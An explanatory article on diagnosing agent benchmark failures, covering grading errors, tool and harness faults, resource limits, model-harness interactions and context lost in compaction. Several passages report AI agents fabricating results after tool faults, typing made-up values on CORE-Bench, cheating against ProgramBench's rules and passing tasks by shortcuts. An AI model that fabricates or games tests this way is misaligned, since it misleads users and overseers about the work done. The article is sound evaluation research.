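The engineers formed a view of each task before reading the filter's analysis, which limits how much it could influence them. But they reviewed only flagged tasks. Without a sample of the 445 unflagged tasks, we can't estimate how many broken ones the filter missed, and the true share of broken tasks could be higher than either count.

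### Grading errors that weak agents hide

Anthropic's account of CORE-Bench did not specify how much of Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% came from the new harness and how much from corrected grading. The post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives both figures. Switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the evaluation then raised it to 95%. Kirgis and colleagues report the second step as an underestimate of 17% (percentage points) and attribute it to overly strict ranges for numerical answers, but the post also lists other causes.

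CORE-Bench asks agents to rerun the code of published papers and answer questions about the results. It ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of the next run 95% of the time. The usual formula is the mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n), where n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation of their results and t is a constant that depends on n. If all three runs give the same number, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. An agent then fails if its answer differs in the last decimal place because its computer rounds differently.

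Other tasks had instructions that could validly be read in several ways, but the grader accepted only one. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand on the eight tasks affected by these two problems and graded all of them as correct. It also removed a ninth task because the paper's data was no longer on the web. That left the agent with only two failures.

The benchmark had these faults when it was released, but the best agents then scored around 20%, and few got far enough for the grader's strictness to matter. Opus 4.5 often reached the right answer by a technique that the benchmark's makers hadn't expected. How much the corrections raise a score therefore depends on the agent, and if the team had fixed the grading before changing the harness, the 53 points might have been divided differently between the two changes. A benchmark that passed validation at launch may no longer be sound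 for agents several times as good.

According to the post, each correction to the scoring also makes new results harder to compare with old ones. A developer who corrects the grader while testing a new model should regrade the old model's stored runs with the same grader. Otherwise, score gains from the corrected grader will be mistaken for improvements in the model.

METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has had similar trouble with HCAST, its collection of software tasks. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a broader revision of its test suite, which includes HCAST tasks. METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and updated 53, changing the definition of 40 of them. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, errors in the scoring function,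 and tasks that an agent could easily pass without doing the intended work. Tasks of the last kind raise scores, so METR was correcting scores that were too high as well as too low.

### How well a program can audit a benchmark

All of these audits took a lot of human labour. Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard to automate part of the work. For each task, it gives a language model the instructions, the reference program, the grading script and the configuration of the test environment. In a single call, the model works out what the task requires, then goes through the reference program and then the grading script line by line. It also looks for gaps in the instructions and for missing software or wrong file paths in the environment. A gap counts only if the agent couldn't fill it by inspecting the environment. For example, the instructions can omit the column names in a data file, because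 the agent can look them up, but they have to specify the choice of a statistical threshold.

Before reporting, the model merges findings that one repair would fix and splits those that need separate repairs. Each finding cites the conflicting lines and has a severity and a confidence score. Tu and colleagues warn that the confidence scores are not calibrated, so a finding marked 0.8 isn't necessarily right 80% of the time.

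The most informative test of BenchGuard's accuracy used BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Independently of BenchGuard, experts had re-reviewed 50 BIXBench tasks and revised 17. Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 issues and counted how many of them five models found.

| Findings counted | Expert issues matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Those of Claude Opus 4.6, the best single model | 13 of 24 (54.2%) |
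| Those that at least three of the five models made | 11 of 24 (45.8%) |
| Those of any of the five models | 20 of 24 (83.3%) |

The headline figure of 83.3% thus requires pooling all the findings from five models, and a majority vote does worse than the best model alone. The computing for pooling costs less than $15 for the 50 tasks, but it leaves 383 findings for a person to read. Of these, 272 did not even partly match any issue the experts had found. Tu and colleagues sorted through those 272 in under an hour and judged 24 to be strong signs of a real inconsistency, which came from five distinct faults. In one, which all five models flagged and the experts missed, the reference program silently drops two samples that the instructions never mention.

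A language model also decided which findings matched which issues. When Tu and colleagues repeated the matching with two other models, the pooled total fell from 20 to 19 with one and 17 with the other. They checked the 20 original matches by hand and found none wrong, so those models had probably rejected some valid matches.

Of the 24 expert issues, 21 were instructions that left something out and three were errors in the reference. None was a grader fault, so the test gives no estimate of how often BenchGuard would catch one. The 12 defects that ScienceAgentBench's creators confirmed do include a grader fault, the one with the drug names. But BenchGuard originally found those 12, so its high recovery rate on them is not an independent measure.

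Showing the auditor what an agent did has mixed effects. On ScienceAgentBench, adding the agents' programs raised the share of known defects that Opus 4.6 found from 83.3% to 91.7%. On BIXBench, adding summaries of the agents' runs lowered the share it found from 54.2% to 33.3%, although the pooled result rose slightly. An agent's program can reveal an assumption that the benchmark's makers never wrote down, and a short summary may leave it out.

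BenchGuard is also of little use for the refund agent. Tu and colleagues exclude open-ended conversational agents and leave interactive tool-use benchmarks to future work, so BenchGuard has no check for a simulated customer who strays from the script.

### Auditing the passes as well

An audit that examines only failures can inflate the score even if every correction it makes is right. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks. An auditor reviews the 40 failures, finds that 10 come from broken tasks, and removes those tasks. Nobody reviews the 60 passes, six of which are false because the grader missed a serious mistake.

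| What the auditor corrects | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |
| The 10 broken tasks among the failures | 60 ÷ 90 = 66.7% |
| The 10 broken tasks and the six false passes | 54 ÷ 90 = 60% |

The one-sided audit raises the score by 6.7 points, while a complete audit leaves it unchanged. The six false passes stay in the denominator because the agent failed tasks that were sound. If those tasks were impossible to grade properly, they would also have to be removed, and the score would be 54 ÷ 84 = 64.3%. Similarly, when a sound task was marked as a failure only because the grader was wrong, the auditor can keep the task in the count and regrade the run as a pass, as the CORE-Bench team did in eight cases.

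Audits mostly examine failures, because failures prompt people to investigate. The first step of Kirgis and colleagues' rubric is to set aside passing runs. OpenAI chose the SWE-bench Verified problems for its audit because a model had failed them, and the CORE-Bench post describes regrading only answers that the grader had rejected. Each of these audits shows that the evaluation rejected good work, but none estimates how much bad work it accepted.

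False passes were possible on SWE-bench Pro, where the reviewers looked for both. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the main fault the engineers chose most often was tests that check too little, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. OpenAI calls this the largest difference between the two reviews. Incomplete solutions can pass such tests, and an automated audit may well undercount the tests with this fault.

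The scores on that benchmark also imply that models passed some of the broken tasks. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 of 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes must be on broken tasks. With the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, the minimum is 105. Not all of these passes are false, since a model may have guessed a requirement that the instructions left out and written good code. But correcting the score by excusing failures on broken tasks, while still counting the passes, will overstate what the model can do.

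Fixing an evaluation can raise or lower scores. A repaired version of ScienceAgentBench came out after Tu and colleagues reported their findings. In five published comparisons of the old and new versions, four scores rose by 0.3 to 2.0 points and one fell by 1.9.

An auditor therefore needs to read a random sample of the passes as well as the failures. In the example above, a sample of 20 from the 60 passes would contain two of the six false ones on average, with about an 8% chance of containing none. A sample that size is usually enough to reveal a problem but too small to measure it precisely. Hiding the grade from the reviewer also helps, because a reviewer who knows it may look for excuses for the failed runs and skim the successful ones.

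Someone reviewing a pass must look beyond the final state. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) does this for τ-Bench by measuring separately what an agent did and what it said about the policy. In the refund case, an agent might issue the correct $412 without first checking the fare rules, or tell the customer that every ticket is refundable. The database would look right in both cases. Whether the run is a false pass depends on what the task required. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study in which project maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed, many of them for poor readability or for ignoring the project's conventions. If the task asked only for a working repair, those passes are valid, and the benchmark measures less than a maintainer needs. A pass obtained by a shortcut is false by any standard. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports one such pass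 on CORE-Bench, in which an agent typed in made-up values after the paper's code failed.

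## Separating tool and harness faults from model faults

If the evaluation is sound, the next step is to check the tools and the harness before the model, because an engineer can often test them without running the model. For example, the engineer can resend a recorded tool call and read the reply. Showing that the model was at fault, by contrast, takes repeated reruns.

### Five cases and their traces

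| What happened | In the refund run | Evidence in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The tool returned an error | The refund service answers a correct request with "unavailable" | A valid call reached the tool, and the raw reply is an error |
| The tool returned a wrong result that looked right | The service reports success and records nothing | The reply looks normal, but the database contradicts it |
| The harness garbled a valid call or result | The model asks for $412 and the tool receives $41.20 | The model's output differs from what the tool received, or the raw reply differs from the text in the next input |
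| The model made a bad call | The model requests a refund on another customer's booking | The call is already wrong in the model's output, although the input held the right booking |
| A limit ended the run | The harness stops the run one step before the refund | The last entry names a time, memory, step or token limit |

A tool can return an error message while working correctly. If a refund service rejects a request because it has no booking number, the fault is in the request. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a less clear case from CrewAI, a framework for building agents. The model called a tool for asking a coworker a question but left out the coworker's name. The harness filled in an empty value and ran the tool anyway, and the user saw only "'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'". The tool's code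 produced the message, but the model had left out the name and the harness had run the call without checking it.

A valid call can also go wrong after it leaves the model. In another of their cases, a model working in Google's Gemini-CLI wrote a commit message (the note that describes a change to code) containing backticks. The harness passed the message through the command shell, which treats text between backticks as a command, and that text disappeared from the message. Reading the model's output alone would not reveal this fault, because the output was correct.

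When the call was already wrong in the model's output, it is worth tracing the wrong argument to its source. If the model refunded the wrong booking because the lookup tool had returned the wrong booking, a tool fault caused the bad call. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) automates this tracing in SafeActBench, a benchmark of 656 cases in which agents issue refunds, update records and take similar actions. Its evaluator keeps a ledger of which tool reply each fact came from and which item it describes. An agent that has read the amount $49.99 from charge C1 has not established the amount of charge C2, even if the two are equal.

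### Three tests

The easiest test is to repeat the recorded call by hand, without the model or the harness. This needs a copy of the environment as it was before the call, because repeating a refund on the live system could pay the customer twice. It helps to try both the arguments the model generated and those the tool received. If the model's version works and the received version fails, the harness garbled the call. If both fail and the call is valid, the tool is broken.

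If both work, the tool may fail only some of the time. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) broke tools to see how agents reacted. They set timeouts, network errors and locked databases to clear on half of all retries, so repeating such a call once has a 50% chance of making the tool look healthy. The chance that five repeats all succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

When a tool reports success, an engineer has to compare the claimed effect with the state of the environment. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HarnessFix, a system for diagnosing and repairing harnesses. For each step, HarnessFix records whether the call succeeded and what it changed. In one run on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps, an agent sent a request to the payment app Venmo. The reply was "API call caught",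 and HarnessFix labelled the step a success with no observable external effect. Its developers treat this as a flaw in the harness's completion guard, which checks that a task has had its intended effect before the run ends. A better guard would stop the agent from finishing too early, but somebody would still have to repeat the call to learn why no payment went through.

Some services accept a request immediately but carry it out later, so the comparison has to allow for the delay. Otherwise, a pending refund will look like one the tool never recorded.

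The third test applies the replacement test to the tool's result. The engineer replaces the bad reply with a known-good one, writes the refund to the database as a working tool would have, and reruns the agent from that point several times. If the agent keeps failing, there is another fault, which may be in the model.

### Wrong results that look right

Kaynar and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much damage each kind of tool fault does. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and injected one of nine faults at a chosen point in each run. Every task had another way to reach the answer. They counted an answer as fabricated if it stated wrong or unsupported values as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent said the data was unavailable or gave no result. Here are the results for four of the nine faults.

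| Injected fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data, presented as a normal result | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run with partial data, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", but the correct total was $48,750. The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger, because the fault did not change the tool's output in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired.

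Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Fault type explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model explained 3.8%, so most of the variation came from something else, such as chance or differences between tasks. A second experiment provides better evidence because it kept the fault at the same point and changed only what the tool returned. Agents were correct in 42.0% of runs after a misleading partial result and in 55.6% after a valid but empty one.

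A person reading the trace can be fooled the same way the agent was, because nothing in the tool's reply looks wrong. Checking the agent's answer against the tool's output doesn't always help. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that does this partly in code, and it reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. But one of its checks recomputes totals from the rows the tool returned, and in the revenue example those rows do add up to $32,000. Catching that error requires counting the rows in the database.

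*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studies replies from real web services that look successful but don't answer the request. An agent with no protection gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time, and having a language model rate the results barely helped. A judge that also saw the outcome of a consistency check flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, along with 13.9% of the clean ones. The judge is accurate enough to help choose which calls to repeat by hand, but it raises too many false alarms to justify blaming the tool without repeating them.

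### When a limit ends the run

The last entry in a stopped run shows which limit the run reached, but not why. The model may have kept repeating the same steps, or the limit may have been too tight for any sensible solution. The harness can also be the cause. In one bug in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a command timed out and the harness killed its main process. A secondary process kept running and held the output channel open, so the harness kept waiting for output that never came.

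Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of how resource limits affect scores. Anthropic had noticed that up to 6% of its runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, were failing because of infrastructure errors. The benchmark specifies a recommended amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system killed any run that exceeded this amount, even for a moment, while the official leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

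Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended limits to no cap. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 percentage points. Between strict enforcement and three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1% but the score stayed within the noise, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer crashed had passed, about two of those points must have come from runs that hadn't been crashing, because the extra memory made new solutions possible.

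On one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a standard set of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the run fails during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The memory limit and the AI model's choice both cause the failure, so either more memory or an approach that uses less of it could fix the problem.

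The effect is smaller when tasks need less memory. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than 3 points unless the resource settings are documented and match.

To test whether a limit caused a failure, the engineer raises the limit and reruns the task. If the agent still fails, the limit wasn't the reason. If it passes, someone has to decide whether the limit was part of the task. An airline may reasonably require an answer within ten minutes, in which case an agent that needs twenty has failed. But when a container crashes because of a brief spike in memory use, the crash isn't evidence about the agent's ability to do the job.

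The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set new limits for version 4.0, including an eight-hour time limit for every task. Frontier models now rarely or never run out of time, and most of the remaining errors are refusals and outputs that exceed a token limit. Claude Sonnet 5 still hit token limits. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, while Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. The maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs and think doing so might help, so it is unclear how many of these failures were due to the model's verbosity and how many to the setting.

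### Crossing models with harnesses

A crossed comparison runs every model with every harness on the same tasks. It can reveal faults specific to one pairing, which a developer who tests one model in one harness cannot see. Here are some invented pass rates.

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Model B | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Average | 55% | 55% | 55% |

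Model A does better than model B in harness X, but B beats A by 10 points in harness Y. The averages hide this reversal and make A look like the better model and the harnesses look equally good.

The interaction residual measures how far a pairing departs from what the averages predict:

residual = pair's score − model's average − harness's average + overall average

The residual for model A in harness X is 70 − 60 − 55 + 55 = +10. It is also +10 for B in Y, and −10 for A in Y and B in X. If the model and the harness each added a fixed amount to the score, all four residuals would be zero.

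Now suppose a developer wants to know whether model A or harness Y is responsible for a poor score. Switching to harness X would gain 20 points, and switching to model B would gain 10, so by the replacement test, both are at fault. Yet model B does better in harness Y than in harness X, and harness X does better with model A than with model B. The problem is the combination of model A and harness Y, so the fault can't be assigned to either one alone.

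*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in real agents. The study analysed 52,168 runs, most of which came from running four models in each of four harnesses on six benchmarks, with four attempts at each task. One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, couldn't process images and so missed two of the benchmarks. The results below are for two of the models and two of the harnesses on SWE-bench-45, a set of 45 software problems that would each take an experienced developer at least an hour to solve.

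| | Codex CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1% | 32.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6% | 62.8% |

The valid completion rate measures whether an agent runs properly, separately from whether it solves the task. It is the share of attempts that end normally and leave something the grader can evaluate, whether or not it is correct. An agent that wrongly refuses a refund and closes the conversation has completed validly, but one that issues the refund and then crashes has not. On SWE-bench-45, 25 runs solved the problem but ended abnormally.

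MiniMax scored lower in Codex CLI than in OpenCode, and crashes can't explain all of the difference. Its valid completion rate was 70.6% in Codex CLI and 95.0% in OpenCode. None of the 29.4% of Codex CLI runs that failed to complete validly had solved its problem. If all of them had, the Codex CLI score would have been 60.0%, still below the 62.8% in OpenCode.

Zhang and colleagues calculate interaction residuals for valid completion rather than for scores. Across the six benchmarks, Kimi K2.7 averaged 77.2%, the harness Pi CLI averaged 81.0%, and the overall average was 79.0%. Kimi in Pi CLI reached 87.9%, so its residual is 87.9 − 77.2 − 81.0 + 79.0 = +8.7 points. Kimi's residual in Codex CLI was almost zero, but only because −17.6 points on SWE-bench-45 and +14.4 on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over very long inputs, nearly cancelled out. A residual also depends on which other models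 are in the comparison. On SWE-bench-45, the residual for Qwen3.6 in the DeepAgents harness fell from +15.6 to +9.1 points when DeepSeek was added to the three models in the table, although Qwen's own runs were the same.

A high valid completion rate doesn't rule out a harness fault. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that lasts several simulated days, Kimi validly completed 100% of attempts with Codex CLI and 99% with Pi CLI, but scored only about 12 out of 100 with each. With OpenCode, it validly completed fewer attempts (88%) but scored 70. Zhang and colleagues looked for steps where the model's reasoning announced an action but no action followed. They found these gaps in 40.5% of the Pi CLI runs, 6.75% of the Codex CLI runs and none in the other two harnesses. Within each harness, however, runs with gaps scored less than 1.3 points below runs without them, so something else must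 account for most of the 58-point difference. Comparing the harnesses can't identify the cause, because their prompts, tools and stopping rules all differ at once.

The harness's effect on scores varies widely. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that changing the harness shifted the pass rates of two recent models by at most 8 points, although token use differed by a factor of 40. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of general assistant tasks in which a single model's scores differed by up to 28 points between harnesses. In Zhang and colleagues' results, MiniMax scored 12.7% on LOCA-Bench in Pi CLI and 87.0% in Codex CLI.

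### Bugs that need both the model and the harness

Chen and colleagues' study of bug reports shows what such a mismatch can look like in code. They call a bug "agent-reactive" if it appears only when the model gives a particular response and the harness handles that response badly. To find examples, they collected 32,373 public issue reports from Codex, Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. They used keyword filters to remove requests, questions and bugs that occur before any call to a model, which left 11,288 reports. Of these, 3,037 had enough discussion to analyse. Two of the researchers agreed on categories using a 5% sample, then divided the remaining reports between them.

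The study identified 255 agent-reactive bugs, or 8.4% of the reports examined. This percentage doesn't measure how often agents fail this way, because unnoticed errors aren't reported. Even among the reported bugs, the most common symptom was a silent error, where the agent seemed to work normally but produced a wrong result.

| Symptom | Bugs | Behaviour of the model that set it off | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
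| Silent error | 108 | Ignored an instruction | 67 |
| Crash | 71 | Gave a tool an unexpected value | 62 |
| Error message in place of output | 34 | Used a format the harness couldn't parse | 49 |
| Retry loop | 33 | Took a valid action the harness couldn't manage | 23 |
| Hang | 9 | Other | 54 |

The two halves of the table are separate counts, and one behaviour can lead to several symptoms. When a model gave a tool an unexpected value, LangChain usually crashed (11 of 12 bugs) because it passes the tool's error up to the program. Gemini-CLI often went into a retry loop (13 of 29) because it returns the error to the model, which tries again. The symptom is therefore better evidence of how the harness handles errors than of what went wrong.

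Users and developers often failed to settle who should fix these bugs. In 168 of the 255 cases (66%), users complained about the harness or submitted a change to it. Developers accepted a harness fix in 62 cases and blamed the model in 39. In the other 154, they took no clear position or never replied. One user reported that Codex had overwritten their edits to a file and proposed that the harness check the file's version before each change. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

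The users' preference is weak evidence that the harness was at fault, because they were writing to the harness's developers, and an outsider can submit new code for a harness but can't retrain the model. Even an accepted fix doesn't prove that the harness was at fault. For example, Chen and colleagues report that LangChain's developers made the harness strip a stray "SQLQuery:" from the start of the model's database queries, but the problem would also have gone away if the model had stopped adding that text.

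### Should the model have recovered?

One could object that blaming a broken tool excuses the model too easily, because tools fail in real use and a capable agent should notice the problem and work around it. Whether this objection holds depends on what the diagnosis is for, and there are two conventions.

Under an origin convention, a failure belongs to whichever part broke first, and runs that hit an infrastructure fault don't count towards the agent's score. Lin and colleagues use this convention in SafeActBench, where the agent's own errors count as failures and infrastructure failures only reduce coverage, the share of planned runs that yield a result. This is the right convention for deciding what to repair, or for comparing models on equal terms.

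Under a recovery convention, the agent is responsible for any failure it could reasonably have avoided. TraceElephant's annotators applied a similar rule to components within an agent when they blamed a verifier for missing another component's mistake. This convention suits someone deciding whether to deploy an agent, because customers don't care which part broke first.

Suppose a tool outage affects 10 of 100 runs. The agent passes 63 of the 90 unaffected runs and 3 of the 10 affected ones. It scores 70% (63 ÷ 90) under the origin convention, with 90% coverage, and 66% (66 ÷ 100) under the recovery convention. Discarding only the seven affected runs that failed would give 71% (66 ÷ 93), which is higher than either score and has no justification.

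Excluding runs can also distort the score if faults are more common on harder tasks. Most of the runs that crashed under Anthropic's strictest memory limit would have failed anyway, so excluding them would have made the model look better than it was.

The origin convention hides differences that matter in practice. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered from tool faults at similar rates (67.6% and 62.9%), but DeepSeek fabricated an answer in 5.5% of runs and Haiku in 19.0%. Someone choosing between them for a system with unreliable tools would want to know this, but discarding every faulted run would hide it. Pass/fail grading would hide it too, because an agent that admits it couldn't issue a refund gets the same grade as one that falsely claims it did.

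The recovery convention can be too strict. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into 24 tasks and recorded separately whether six models noticed the problem, changed their plan and reached the right final state. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also did so 26.8% of the time when there was no fault, so some of the apparent detections of wrong values were probably false alarms. Telling the agent to check every result made no difference.

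Noticing faults more often didn't go with recovering more often, either. Reasoning models noticed faults less often than their ordinary counterparts (by 9.3 points) and changed their plans more often (by 10.4 points), but recovered about equally well. Recovery is hard to measure, because even when nothing was broken, repeat runs of a task reached matching final states in just 63.3% of cases. Of the four faults, only a missing tool clearly pushed recovery below that level, to 39.9%. But Kraishan compares only the final state of the environment, so an agent that reads a corrupted amount and repeats it to the customer still counts as having recovered if it leaves the database as it should be.

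The model is to blame for not recovering from a tool or harness fault only if the agent had a working alternative and the trace contains either a sign of trouble or an instruction to check. If an airline's refund service replies "unavailable" and the agent tells the customer that her money is on its way, both the service and the model are at fault. If the service wrongly reports success, the agent has no such warning. It could still have looked the booking up again, and if the airline's instructions told it to confirm every refund that way, skipping the check was the model's mistake.

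## Finding out whether information was lost between steps

When the evaluation and the tools have passed their checks, the remaining possible causes are the model and its input. Context loss means that information available earlier in the run, and still needed, is missing from the model's input at a later step. Anyone with the recorded inputs can check whether something was missing. Showing that the gap caused the failure is harder, because agents sometimes succeed without the lost information and often fail even when their input contains everything they need.

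### Where information drops out

The harness can leave something out of any part of the input it builds.

A harness may shorten a long tool reply to save space. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent saw only a clipped view of a file, which left out a line that the reference repair changes. The agent edited the file anyway, and the next test failed. Such deliberate shortening counts as context loss, whereas a reply that the harness corrupts or loses by mistake is a tool fault.

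The input can also lose old steps as new ones arrive. Agents that operate a desktop computer produce a screenshot at almost every step, and *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept only the latest 20 screenshots in the input.

Compaction requires the writer of the summary to guess what will matter later. *KVMem* (2026) points out that a value in a tool reply may look unimportant at the time but prove essential ten steps later.

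When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent has only what the first one passed on, so the input to inspect after a handoff is the second agent's. In *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 started many sub-agents to collect quiz and assignment details from a course website without giving them the tools they needed. The sub-agents found nothing useful, so the main agent had to do the work itself and eventually made up some of the details.

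Some agents keep notes in a memory outside the input. A note may be missing because the agent never wrote it, or because the memory search didn't return it. *MemAudit* (2026) tells these apart by printing the whole memory and comparing it with what the normal search returns. The evidence was often in the memory, but the normal search couldn't find it.

In all these cases, the model didn't receive the information, but a model can also fail to use a fact that is in its input. Zeng and colleagues describe a model that correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

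### Tracing each fact

The following procedure separates the two kinds of failure.

1. List the facts that a correct action at the failing step required. If the agent failed to do something, the failing step is the last one at which it could still have done it.
2. For each fact, find the last recorded input that contains it.
3. If a fact is absent at the failing step, compare the last input that had it with the next input, and find what removed it.
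4. Restore the fact and rerun from that point several times. Run the same number of reruns without the change.
5. If the fact was present, move it to a prominent place, such as the end of the input, or cut unrelated text, and rerun in the same way.

In the version of the refund case where the summary dropped the request, suppose the harness compacts the conversation after step 9 and the agent closes the case at step 14. Step 14 is the failing step, because the agent could still have issued the refund until then.

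| Fact the agent needed | Step 1: opening message | Step 9: last input before the summary | Step 10: first input after it | Step 14: agent closes the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer wants a refund to her card | Present | Present | Missing | Missing |
| She cancelled a $412 Flex ticket before departure | Not yet looked up | Present | Present | Present |
| The policy allows refunds on cancelled Flex tickets | Not yet looked up | Present | Present | Present |

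Only the request disappears, between steps 9 and 10, so the summary removed it. The agent could have looked up the booking and the policy again, but not the request.

The list of what the agent needed should come from the task and the policy, preferably before anyone reads the summary, because a reader who knows what the summary left out will be tempted to decide that the agent needed it. Searching for a single word is also unreliable, because the word "refund" still appears in the input at step 14, in the sentence about the policy, and the customer may have asked for her "money back".

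If a fact is missing from every column, it was never in the run, so it wasn't lost between steps. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) calls it a retrieval gap when a search agent never reaches the evidence it needs, and traces the problem to the agent's queries. If a better query could have found the fact, the failure is the model's.

### What summaries leave out

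In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran recent models in one harness on three benchmarks of long tasks and varied when and how the harness compacted the history. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same with compaction at 160,000 tokens as at 380,000. With early compaction, the older GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38. They ran each task only twice per setting, so they could have missed smaller effects.

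The summaries lost information even where the scores held steady. One of the benchmarks, ProgramBench, asks agents to rebuild a program from scratch and gives them three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the instructions for writing the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The loss accumulates because each summary draws on the previous one, and nothing in the run restates a lost rule.

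Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to the agent's ability to reread its own files and see what it has built. It can't recover the rules this way, because they exist only in the conversation. The researchers found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions, where the next summary dropped 6.2% of the users' requirements for what to build, 35.9% of their instructions on how to work and 36.8% of their instructions on what to leave alone. An unchanged benchmark score therefore doesn't show that compaction is harmless for an agent that takes instructions from customers.

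Summaries can also leave out exact figures and exceptions. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summarising favours general patterns over specific values and edge cases. In the refund case, the summary "the customer cancelled a ticket" would be accurate but would omit both the $412 and the Flex fare.

Estimates of how much compaction loses vary widely. In the real coding sessions, 81% of the users' constraints survived the next summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted constraints into long histories and found that only 17% survived on average. Their test was harsher in some ways. Most of the summarising models were small or open-weight, two of the methods didn't use a language model to write a summary and kept almost nothing, and many of the histories were unrelated conversations joined together. On one set of histories, retention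 was around 90% at 10,000 tokens but fell as the histories approached 100,000, while the summaries stayed about the same length. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) also found that summary length barely changes with input length, so longer histories have to be compressed more.

The agent's own model often writes the summary, but it is more useful to count a bad summary as context loss than as a model error, because a developer can fix it without replacing the model. Salle and colleagues kept GPT-5.4 as the agent on PaperBench but had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries, and the score dropped from 0.59 to 0.43. Wang and colleagues extracted the constraints separately and appended them to the summary, which preserved more than 90% of them with the same summariser and agent.

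### Restoring a missing fact

A rule's absence from the input doesn't prove that the absence caused the failure. In Salle and colleagues' ProgramBench runs, cheating began before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the input. Someone who looked only at a later step, where a rule was missing, might wrongly conclude that the agent cheated because the summary had dropped that rule.

Mehrotra and colleagues directly tested whether missing information caused failures, using an artificial task of 64 steps. The model alternated between receiving a number to store and recalling an earlier one. Before each step, the harness cleared the input and put back only the four most recent results, so the number the model needed was sometimes missing. At those steps, the four models averaged 11.3% correct with nothing added, 100% with the missing number restored, and 0% with an irrelevant number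 of the same length added instead.

Adding an irrelevant number tested whether any extra text would have helped. It did worse than adding nothing, probably because the models took the number for the answer. The 100% is less impressive than it looks, since the restored number was itself the answer. In a related task, the models had to give the larger of two earlier results, so they still had to compare the numbers after the missing ones were restored. Accuracy over whole runs was 64.2% with nothing added, 71.4% with irrelevant numbers and 100% with the missing ones. The models did fairly well without the missing numbers because a missing number often wasn't the larger of the two.

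Mehrotra and colleagues also checked that each model could do the task with all the information supplied before they attributed failures to missing information. GPT-4.1 Mini could recall numbers perfectly but scored 4% on a task that involved adding earlier results, even with every result in its input. Without this check, its failures on that task would have looked like context loss.

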